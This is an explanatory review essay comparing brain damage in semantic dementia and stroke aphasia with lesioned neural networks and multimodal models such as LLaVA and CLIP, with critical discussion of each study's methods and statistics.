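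Results from the patients are good evidence that some knowledge of how objects look can outlast most knowledge of what they are. They do not show that the two are independent, because object decision got worse in most patients as the disease progressed. A test of what an image model still recognises after ablation should include real objects that look odd and false ones that look normal, because otherwise a model that has lost everything specific about camels could still pass.

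### A network with a hub

*Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) presented a network that learned to connect how things look with what people say about them. It had 64 units for visual features (such as being round), 40 for names, and 111 for statements (such as "can fly"). All of these connected in both directions to a hub of 64 further units, which also connected to one another. The hub corresponds to the front of the temporal lobes.

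Each unit repeatedly updates its activity from the activity of the units connected to it. In simplified form,

$$a_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j - 2\Big)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To show the network a canary, the experimenter switches on the canary's visual features and lets activity circulate until it stops changing. A stable pattern of this kind is called an attractor, because activity that starts near it tends to move towards it. In the trained network, the pattern for a canary includes its name and the statements that are true of it.

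Training only required the hub to produce the right words from a picture and the right picture features from a word, so the network's knowledge lies in its weights, and no hub unit stands for a feature such as "has wings".

The training set had 48 invented objects in six categories. Rogers and colleagues based the objects' features on volunteers' written descriptions and drawings of some 60 real objects. Animals shared many features with one another, and man-made objects shared few. Fruits formed a separate group in the descriptions but looked more like man-made objects in the drawings.

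To imitate the disease, they removed a random share of all the connections, without any retraining. They repeated this many times at each level of damage and compared the average results with those of patients:

| Task | Pattern in both patients and network |
|---|---|
| Naming pictures | With more damage, more objects get no name. Names of similar things become more common and then rarer. Names from the wrong domain, such as a tool's name for an animal, are rare. |
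| Sorting | Sorting into living and man-made things survives longer than sorting into narrower groups, and pictures are easier than words. |
| Matching a word to one of two pictures | Errors are most common when the two pictures show similar things. |
| Drawing | Distinctive features disappear, and features common to similar things appear where they don't belong. |

In the network, these errors arise because similar objects have neighbouring attractors. To distinguish a zebra from a horse, the hub has to keep the stripes active. After damage, its activity may drift out of the small region that produces stripes and settle into the pattern for a horse. Features shared by most animals survive longer because a much larger region of hub activity produces them.

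The network's hub represented fruits as similar to man-made objects. This led to another prediction, a surprising one, that damage would make it hard to classify fruit as living or man-made but leave narrower sorting intact. The most severely impaired patients classified pictures of fruit as living or man-made no better than chance, yet almost always sorted them correctly when the choices were land animals, air creatures, and fruit and vegetables. The lack of a man-made category must have made the narrower choice easier, but the usual order of difficulty was clearly reversed. Unlike the patients, however, the network left out more features when drawing man-made objects than when drawing animals.

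The network shows that one hub is enough to produce many of the patients' errors. It cannot show that the brain lacks a separate store of shapes, because Rogers and colleagues built it without one. They also gave it features such as "has limbs" directly, so it doesn't explain how a system derives those features from pixels.

### A partial replication

Guest and Cooper (2012), in *Semantic Cognition*, rebuilt the network from its published description. They made a statistically equivalent set of objects and trained the network until it behaved like the intact original. Then they removed between 10% and 90% of its connections.

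The damaged network again made more errors when it drew from a name than when it copied a picture from memory, and errors on both tasks increased with damage. But its naming errors differed from those of patients. With 10% to 70% of the connections gone, its most common error was a name from the wrong domain, like calling a horse a car, which patients almost never do. The network also lost the ability to sort pictures into living and man-made things, which the patients kept until late in the disease. In drawings, it mostly added more wrong features to man-made objects than to animals, while patients and the original network did the reverse.

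Guest and Cooper could not find the cause. The original paper does not fully specify its learning algorithm, and they used a different learning rate and far more training. The random starting weights may also have mattered. Guest and Cooper call their results preliminary, and they think an error of their own is unlikely but do not rule it out. If the cause is something other than such an error, the hub design and the structure of the objects are not enough on their own to produce the patients' errors.

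Rogers and colleagues repeated each lesion up to 100 times, which guards against results that depend on which connections happened to be chosen. But they seem to have used copies of one trained network, so the repeats cannot show whether another network, trained on the same objects from different starting weights, would fail differently. Guest and Cooper recommend reporting results from several trained networks, and the same advice applies to image models where training several is practical.

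### Removing connections or disturbing them

Herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, can damage much the same regions as semantic dementia. Yet patients who have had it often know much less about living things than about man-made ones, while patients with semantic dementia usually lose knowledge of both to a similar degree. *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* (Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers, 2007) tested whether the kind of damage could explain this difference, using a version of the hub network. Removing connections simulated semantic dementia, and adding random noise to the weights simulated encephalitis. Only the noise produced a marked deficit for living things.

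The crowding of the animals in the hub may explain this. Noise shifts the hub's activity in a random direction, and a small shift is enough to turn the pattern for a horse into the nearby pattern for a zebra. The pattern for a hammer has no such close neighbours. Removing connections, by contrast, weakens the activity for both kinds of object.

Ablating units in an image model can remove information and also feed misleading information to later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing may most impair the recognition of categories with many close neighbours, such as breeds of dog. A researcher could then find a selective deficit for dogs even though the ablated units had no special role in recognising them. Repeating the test with a different replacement value would help to reveal this error.

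### Damage on both sides

The effect of brain damage also depends on how it is spread. It is commonly observed that damage to one side of the brain often has little effect, while the same amount divided between both sides can be disastrous. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013) found the same difference in networks with two halves. Damage weakens and distorts a half's output. If only one half is damaged, its weakened output counts for less, and the intact half dominates. If both are damaged, both send distorted output and neither can correct the other.

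A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose each half sends $N$ contributions of equal size $w$ to a score, and damage removes contributions at random. Removing a share $d$ from one half takes away as many, on average, as removing $d/2$ from each. But the random variation in the score differs:

$$\text{one half: } N w^2\, d(1-d) \qquad\qquad \text{both halves: } N w^2\, d\left(1-\tfrac{d}{2}\right)$$

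At $d = 0.5$, damage split between both halves causes 1.5 times as much variance as the same total damage to one half, and at $d = 0.9$ it causes 5.5 times as much. At $d = 1$, a single damaged half sends no signals, so it can't send misleading ones, while two half-destroyed halves still can.

Random-unit controls usually match the targeted units in number and layer. If two groups of units do the same job and the targeted units all belong to one of them, removing random units from both groups could do more harm than removing the targeted ones, which would then look unimportant. A fairer control would also match how concentrated the damage is.

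### Relearning between losses

Semantic dementia progresses over years, during which patients keep seeing and using objects. Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, asked whether relearning from this experience could shape what patients lose. They trained a small network to give the features of objects arranged in a hierarchy, from broad groups at level 1 to the finest distinctions at level 4. They then deleted its hidden neurons one after another, either leaving the remaining weights alone or retraining the network for 200 passes through the data after each deletion. The table gives the error as a percentage of an untrained network's error.

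| Hidden neurons | Retraining | Error on broad features | Error on fine features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 58.25% | 79.88% |
| Linear | 200 passes | 0.0% | 62.50% |
| With a threshold (ReLU) | none | 51.50% | 84.50% |
| With a threshold (ReLU) | 200 passes | 2.75% | 62.50% |

Without retraining, the network lost broad and fine knowledge together, though it lost somewhat more of the fine knowledge. Retraining kept the broad features almost intact, as they are in patients for a long time. When some objects appeared twice as often as others during retraining, the network also began to assign their features to the rarer objects, much as a patient calls a pig a "dog".

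The likely reason is easiest to see in the linear network, which computes its output as $W_2 W_1 X$, where $X$ holds the objects and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices. With $k$ hidden neurons left, $W_2 W_1$ can represent at most $k$ independent distinctions. Retraining uses this capacity for the distinctions that reduce the error most, which are the broad ones because they affect the most objects. Without retraining, each neuron may carry a little of every distinction, so each deletion weakens all of them.

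Jarvis and colleagues limit their claim to networks with a linear output, and they represented objects as lists of features, not pictures. The 2004 hub network, which had nonlinear output units, lost fine distinctions first without any retraining. Guest and Cooper's version, also nonlinear, lost broad distinctions early. So relearning is one way to produce the patients' pattern, but perhaps not the only one. The idea that relearning happens in semantic dementia is still a hypothesis, since the evidence for relearning comes mainly from sudden injuries such as strokes.

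Most ablations of image models correspond to the condition without retraining. If a classifier starts to confuse dogs with hammers after a researcher removes a tenth of its units in one step, this does not show that it organises its knowledge differently from people. A network organised in the same way as people's knowledge might also fail like this if it had no chance to relearn. Retraining between ablations would make the comparison with patients fairer, but it would also change the model, so the result would no longer show which units the original model relied on.

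### How a brain lesion differs from an ablation

| | Semantic dementia | Usual ablation of an image model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Affects regions on both sides of the brain, whatever their cells respond to | Removes units chosen for what they respond to |
| Gradualness | Progresses over years | Happens in one step |
| Relearning | Possible throughout | None, because the weights are frozen |
| Connections | Cells die, and links between regions can fail | The activity of units changes, but the weights stay |

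If the weights stay frozen, removing a hundred units one at a time leaves the same network as removing them all at once. An experimenter who wants to imitate a progressive disease therefore has to let the network learn between removals.

Damaging connections can have effects that removing units does not. Rogers and colleagues expect that cutting the links between the hub and vision would make animals hard to tell apart, because animals share so many visual features. Cutting links to the areas that control action might do the same for tools, which people handle in similar ways. In both cases the hub would be intact. In a vision-language model, the closest equivalent is to block attention between chosen tokens, as Neo and colleagues did, while leaving every unit in place.

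## Stroke patients compared with multimodal models

Aphasia is a language impairment that often follows a stroke in the left half of the brain. Unlike patients with semantic dementia, many people with aphasia can recognise objects they cannot name. Researchers have combined data from stroke patients with multimodal models in two ways. Some damage the model and look for patients who make the same errors. Others leave the model intact and measure how closely it still resembles the brain of a patient whose visual and language areas are partly disconnected from each other. The first approach has produced more impressive numbers, but the second is a better test of stored knowledge.

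### Noise in one layer at a time

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues gave the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6 the Philadelphia Naming Test, a set of 175 pictures that clinicians use with aphasia patients. LLaVA's language model, Vicuna-13B, has 40 layers. When asked for a single word, the intact model named 158 pictures correctly. The researchers dropped the other 17 and scaled all later counts to a 175-picture total.

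They damaged one layer of the language model at a time, by disturbing its weights instead of removing units. In each run they chose a random share of the layer's 5,120 units, from 10% to 100%, and changed every weight that belonged to those units:

$$w \leftarrow w\,(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The noise was heavy, with $\sigma$ ranging from 1.1 to 2.0. About 18% of the affected weights change sign at the lowest level and about 31% at the highest, so in Li and Janson's terms the damage involves spoofing as well as deletion. The researchers tested 4,000 settings (40 layers, ten shares and ten noise levels), each with 50 random seeds that determined which units the noise hit.

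Yang and colleagues chose noise because it matched patients best. In an early comparison with 81 patients, noise gave a full match for 36.5% of them, while two methods that set weights to zero gave 26.5% and 6.7%. (The paper describes those two methods in nearly the same terms, so the gap between them is hard to explain.)

### Seven kinds of answer

The 278 patients in the main comparison had taken the same naming test. A trained classifier sorted the model's answers into the seven types that clinicians use. The table gives the paper's example answers for a picture of a butterfly, some of the damaged model's answers, and the average number of answers of each type per patient, out of 175.

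| Type | For "butterfly" | From the damaged model | Patients' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly | | 82.7 |
| Semantic (related meaning) | moth | "corn" for peas | 7.3 |
| Formal (similar sound) | buttercup | "pair" for pear | 20.3 |
| Mixed (both) | dragonfly | "pencil" for pen | 1.6 |
| Unrelated word | table | "ideas" for tractor | 10.7 |
| Neologism (invented word) | flitterfly | "sassd" for tractor | 14.0 |
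| No response | silence, a description, "I don't know" | | 38.4 |

Six of the error types appeared in the damaged model about as often as they do in patients, but formal errors did not. Patients who make mainly formal errors make 67 of them on average, or 38% of their answers, whereas the model reached only about 8.4% at its most susceptible layer. The table's example of a formal error is also doubtful, because a patient who said "pair" aloud would be right.

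Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the model finds words. The model works with chunks of spelling and has no index of words by sound, so when noise disturbs its choice, it tends to produce a string that is not a word, whereas a patient might produce a real word that sounds similar.

### Matching by search

A patient and a model run match on one type of answer if their counts differ by no more than a set tolerance. Yang and colleagues derived the tolerances from people who had taken the test twice, which sensibly allows for normal variation. But some tolerances are wide, such as the one for neologisms (invented words), which is about 23 answers when the patients averaged 14. If it applies in both directions, as it seems to, a model that produced no neologisms would match the average patient on that type of answer.

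The researchers then searched all 200,000 runs for the best match to each patient. At least six of the seven types matched for 97.8% of patients, and all seven matched for 79.5%. The result depends heavily on how much searching the rule allows:

| Runs considered for each patient | Six or more types match | All seven match |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all 200,000 | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Best of the 4,000 settings with one seed (average over seeds) | 90.9% | 65.9% |
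| Median over the 50 seeds, at the patient's best setting | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Best of five random settings | 34.9% | |
| One random setting | 13.4% | |

If a random run matches a given patient with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each run had a one in 50,000 chance of matching a particular patient, 200,000 independent runs would have a 98% chance of producing at least one match. The real runs are not independent, since they all damage the same model and use the same pictures, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how easily a search this large can find a match.

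The six-of-seven rule is also lenient, because it can count a patient as well matched by a model that does not make that patient's most characteristic mistake. Formal errors dominated the profiles of 24.5% of the patients, and the model can hardly produce such errors, yet only six patients went unmatched, four of whom had mainly formal errors. For the other patients with mainly formal errors, these could be the one error type that the rule allowed the model to miss.

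To show that the matches were not luck, Yang and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random draw many times. They drew five of the model's settings at random and counted the patients whom at least one setting matched on six or more types. They did the same with artificial profiles, which the main text describes as drawing the count for each type independently. The model's settings matched 34.86% of patients, and the artificial profiles matched 25.82%. So the model's combinations of errors resemble the patients' somewhat more than independent counts would, but the advantage disappeared with a threshold of five types (62.65% against 63.38%). This interpretation is a little less clear because the supplement describes the artificial profiles as keeping the correlations between types.

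More importantly, the comparison allows five tries, but the headline result used 200,000. A fair baseline would search 200,000 artificial profiles for the best match to each patient, and I expect it would match a large share of the patients. The median of 55.8% is more persuasive than the headline figure because it describes what a setting typically does when different random seeds change which units get the noise, but the researchers had picked each setting using those same seeds. A cleaner test would choose the setting on half of the pictures and predict the patient's errors on the other half.

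### One error profile, several places

Even if all the matches were genuine, they would not show where a model keeps its knowledge of objects, because damage in different places can produce the same profile. For six example patients, Yang and colleagues compared the setting with the single best run to the setting with the best median over seeds. For each patient, the two settings damaged different layers. One patient's settings were light damage to 10% of layer 10 and heavier damage to 30% of layer 34. Both settings could match at least six types for every patient.

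Confining the noise to the units a localizer ranked highest also made little difference, with the share of well-matched patients going from 59.4% to 58.3% (using medians over 20 seeds). The researchers call these "language units", but the localizer ranked units by how differently they responded to the test's own pictures and did not compare language with anything else. The control is also weak when the damage is extensive. If noise affects 80% of a layer, a random set contains about 80% of any targeted set. So the result shows that the matching doesn't need these particular units, but it is poor evidence that no specialised units exist.

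Yang and colleagues kept the vision encoder and the adapter intact throughout, which was reasonable because aphasia usually spares visual recognition. But this meant the experiment could not test whether the encoder stores knowledge about objects.

Naming errors are ambiguous. A model that answers "corn" for a picture of peas may no longer distinguish the two foods, or it may still recognize peas but be unable to produce the word. Further questions could separate these cases. If the damaged model can still tell from the picture that this food grows in pods, and can pick the right photograph when given the typed word "peas", it has lost little more than the ability to produce the name. If it fails those tests too but can describe carrots and tractors normally, a loss of knowledge becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues claim only that the outputs correspond, and state that this does not imply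 that the mechanisms do.

### The same symptoms in different proportions

Earlier papers had reported that damage to text-only language models can reproduce particular types of aphasia. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical about such resemblances and suspected that labelling by aphasia type was too coarse. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, they compared detailed lists of symptoms instead.

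The researchers used five text-only models with about a billion parameters each. For each lesion, they set 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. The damaged models then did short language tasks, such as repeating a sentence. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms, including unclear meaning, repetition and very short utterances. It scored 112,426 outputs from damaged models and 6,000 texts from people: 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

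Every symptom on the list appeared in the damaged models, but the frequency and mixture of symptoms were very different from the human data. Some lesions did look more like one type of aphasia than another, as the earlier papers had found, but a lesion can meet that standard without closely matching patients. For example, if one patient group showed symptom A in 60% of its texts and symptom B in 20%, and another group showed the reverse, a damaged model with rates of 12% and 5% would be closer to the first group. Someone who reported only the nearest label would say that the model had reproduced that type of aphasia, although it showed the symptoms only a fifth to a quarter as often.

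Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and that damaging another system that uses language doesn't necessarily produce them.

They also found that larger models were harder to disturb. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablation in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. But noise in a single layer of the larger Vicuna-13B can destroy its ability to name things altogether. This difference would make sense if much of the harm in the naming study came from the false information that noise adds. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks differ and the naming study disturbed all of a layer's matrices together.

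### From a model's errors to a map of the brain

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tried to go further by assigning a brain lesion to each kind of damage in a model. Several of them also worked on the naming study, which used the same version of LLaVA and the same kind of noise.

The researchers first used the stroke patients' mix of errors to predict their brain damage. They fitted a linear regression for each of 24 language-related regions in the left half of the brain, predicting how much of the region the stroke had destroyed. The naming data came from 214 patients and the sentence-completion data from 184. The errors predicted the damage only roughly. Even in the best-predicted region, naming errors accounted for only 26% of the variation in damage between patients.

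Next they gave the regression a damaged model's errors, and it predicted a brain lesion. To check this prediction, they averaged the actual lesions of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, then correlated that average with the predicted lesion. They compared this correlation with the one for five randomly chosen patients.

The patients with similar errors gave a higher correlation than random patients for 67.1% of 1,987 kinds of damage in the naming test and for 68.3% of 2,228 in sentence completion. The mean gain was small, 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion (the medians were 0.073 and 0.081). The p-values are below $10^{-23}$, but the calculation counts each kind of damage as separate evidence, even though all of them come from one model and one group of patients.

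I don't think a language model is needed to get this result. For any profile of errors, the regression predicts the damage that usually accompanies it in the patients. The five most similar patients will tend to have that damage, because the regression learned from those same patients. Even a randomly generated profile, as long as it resembled the profiles that people produce, should lead to a predicted lesion that fits the similar patients better than randomly chosen ones. The test mostly confirms that similar errors go with similar lesions in people. To show that the model contributes anything, the researchers would need to run invented profiles through the same procedure and find that the model's profiles do clearly better.

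The same problem affects a second finding. When the model's errors were mostly about meaning, the predicted damage lay more in the brain's ventral pathway, which researchers associate with meaning. When the errors were mostly about sound, it lay more in the dorsal pathway, which handles speech sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern may come from the patients they trained the regression on. Two of them also declare ownership interests in companies with patents on the method.

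The two LLaVA studies also disagree about the layers. Fridriksson and colleagues report that semantic errors peaked with damage to roughly layers 8 to 20 and that the earliest layers were fairly robust. Yang and colleagues found semantic errors mainly with damage to layers 17 to 29, and damage to the first layer was the most harmful, reducing average accuracy to 20.2%. The settings differed, so both results may be correct, but the two studies' error patterns suggest different conclusions about what each layer does.

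### Comparing patterns of similarity

In *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language affects how the visual cortex represents objects. For comparison, they used three undamaged image networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. CLIP's image encoder learned from pictures with captions, a standard ResNet-50 learned from pictures with category labels, and MoCo learned from pictures alone.

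A network and a brain have no units in common, so nobody can compare their activity directly. Representational similarity analysis gets around this by comparing which objects each system treats as alike. For every pair of objects, the researcher correlates the two activity patterns and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a distance:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(\text{pattern}_i,\ \text{pattern}_j)$$

The distances for all pairs form one table for the brain and one for each model. The researcher then correlates the tables by rank. Here is an invented example with three fruits.

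| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon and lime | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lemon and strawberry | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lime and strawberry | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Model A puts the pairs in the same order as the brain, so its rank correlation with the brain is 1. Model B ranks lemon and lime as the least similar pair, and its correlation is −0.5. The method does not show which property makes lemon and lime alike. It could be their shape, the texture of their peel, or the knowledge that both are sour.

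Because the three networks partly agree with one another, Chen, Liu and colleagues measured what each one explained beyond the others. In four sets of brain scans from people without brain damage, CLIP explained something about the visual cortex that ResNet-50 and MoCo did not. One set came from 32 people who had been deaf from early in life and named the pictures in sign language. CLIP's advantage was about the same for them as for hearing people who spoke, so the advantage is less likely to depend on the sound of words. This does not prove that language is responsible, because captions also describe which objects go together, like a hammer and a hand, and people can learn that by watching.

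### Patients with a weakened connection

If CLIP's advantage comes from the brain's language system, it should shrink when the visual cortex is cut off from that system. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this with 33 patients at least three months after their strokes. The patients could perceive objects normally, and the strokes had spared the part of the visual cortex under study. In the scanner, they saw grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is typically red, which requires stored knowledge of colour.

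A second kind of scan measured white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. It tracks how strongly water diffuses in one direction, as it does along intact fibres. The researchers used these measurements to estimate how well each patient's left visual cortex was still connected to several language areas.

The preprint *Language modulates vision* (2025) reports that the models' fit to patients' visual cortex activity varied with the strength of the connection to the left angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain that helps to combine word meanings. After adjustment for total lesion size, a weaker connection went with a worse fit for CLIP (r = 0.41) and a better fit for MoCo (r = −0.50). The corresponding connections to the right angular gyrus showed no such relation, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.12.

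Noise alone is unlikely to explain the opposite signs. Patients with more damage may give noisier scans, but that should make every model fit worse, and MoCo fit better. The visual cortex of patients with a weak connection seems to have arranged the objects more by how they look. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the language areas may normally influence the visual cortex while a person is looking at something, or that the visual cortex may have reorganised itself in the months after the stroke.

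### How much 33 patients can show

With 33 patients, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.66 for a correlation of 0.41, and about −0.72 to −0.18 for one of −0.50. So the direction of both correlations is fairly well supported, but their size is very uncertain.

The researchers also tested connections to six language areas and found an effect for one, the angular gyrus (overall regression F(4, 28) = 3.50, p ≈ 0.019). That result would not remain significant after a strict correction for six tests, although MoCo's correlation on its own probably would.

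The two correlations are not separate findings, because CLIP's and MoCo's distance tables are themselves correlated, at 0.43 to 0.63 depending on the set of pictures. When a statistical method separates the contributions of two correlated measures, an error that overestimates CLIP's contribution tends to underestimate MoCo's. Some of the contrast between 0.41 and −0.50 could come from this trade-off. The comparison also uses only 91 distances, one for each pair of the 14 objects.

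Stroke damage is also not randomly assigned, and a stroke that harms one bundle of fibres usually harms its neighbours. Adjusting for lesion size does not adjust for lesion location. The patients with a weak connection may also have had more trouble with the colour task itself, and may have relied on how the fruit looked because they could not recall its colour.

The three networks differ in their training data as well as their use of language. OpenAI trained CLIP on its own large collection of captioned pictures, while the other two networks learned from ImageNet. In earlier work that the researchers cite, a CLIP-style model lost part of its advantage when compared with a model trained on the same pictures without captions. For this reason, the published paper includes control analyses with matched training data. Differences in training data cannot by themselves explain why CLIP's fit varies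 with the state of a patient's white matter. But they leave it unclear what patients lost along with the connection, because CLIP may have learned something from its larger collection that has little to do with captions.

Colour is a further problem, because the patients saw grey pictures while Chen, Liu and colleagues gave the networks coloured versions, as none of the networks handled the grey ones well. CLIP's input therefore showed that a strawberry and a tomato are both red, while the patients had to remember it. MoCo received the same colours, but it learned by matching distorted copies of a picture. This training usually includes changes of colour, which teach a network to ignore colour. If MoCo's training included them, CLIP's table would partly group the fruits by colour and MoCo's mostly by shape and texture. A patient who could no longer recall colours would then fit CLIP's table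 worse and MoCo's better, whatever CLIP had learned from captions. The researchers could check this by adding a fourth table of differences in typical colour alone and testing whether CLIP's correlation with the connection remains.

If this alternative is right, the result is still evidence about stored knowledge, but the comparison with CLIP detected a different kind of knowledge.

### Colour knowledge with and without language

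*Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025), from the same research group, tests colour more directly. It also reports on 33 stroke patients, apparently the same ones, of whom 18 had damage on the left, 11 on the right and 4 on both sides. Patients with a weaker connection between the visual cortex and a language area at the front of the temporal lobe had weaker representations of objects' typical colours in the visual cortex and did worse on tests of colour knowledge.

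This evidence is stronger in one respect, because it links the connection both to what patients could do and to their brain activity. But it points to a different connection. Semantic dementia affects the same part of the brain, so this location fits the older evidence on object knowledge better than the angular gyrus does. Perhaps the temporal connection carries specific facts such as colour, while the connection to the angular gyrus has a broader effect on which objects seem related. With so few patients, chance may also have determined which of several damaged connections reached significance in each analysis.

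Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, report that monkeys' brains also represent the typical colours of objects, although monkeys have no developed language system. A brain can therefore store this kind of knowledge without language, even if the human visual cortex normally relies on a connection to language areas to use it.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how humans and monkeys responded to the same natural pictures. CLIP predicted the human responses better, while the monkeys' responses more closely matched MoCo and low-level properties of the pictures. Patients with a weak connection seem to differ from other people in the same direction as monkeys do. However, language probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because knowledge of how people use tools also helped to predict the human responses, and CLIP's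 advantage was smaller for animals and other living things.

These results use CLIP to measure what the brain has stored. They support the view that the similarities CLIP represents between objects go beyond low-level cues, but they do not show that CLIP uses that information when it labels a picture. An ablation could test whether it does. A researcher could remove a chosen set of heads from CLIP, recompute its table of distances, and check whether the ablated model fits the disconnected patients better than the intact model does, and healthy people worse. Removing random heads from the same layers would serve as the control, and a naming test on the same fruits would show whether CLIP's labels depend on the information removed.
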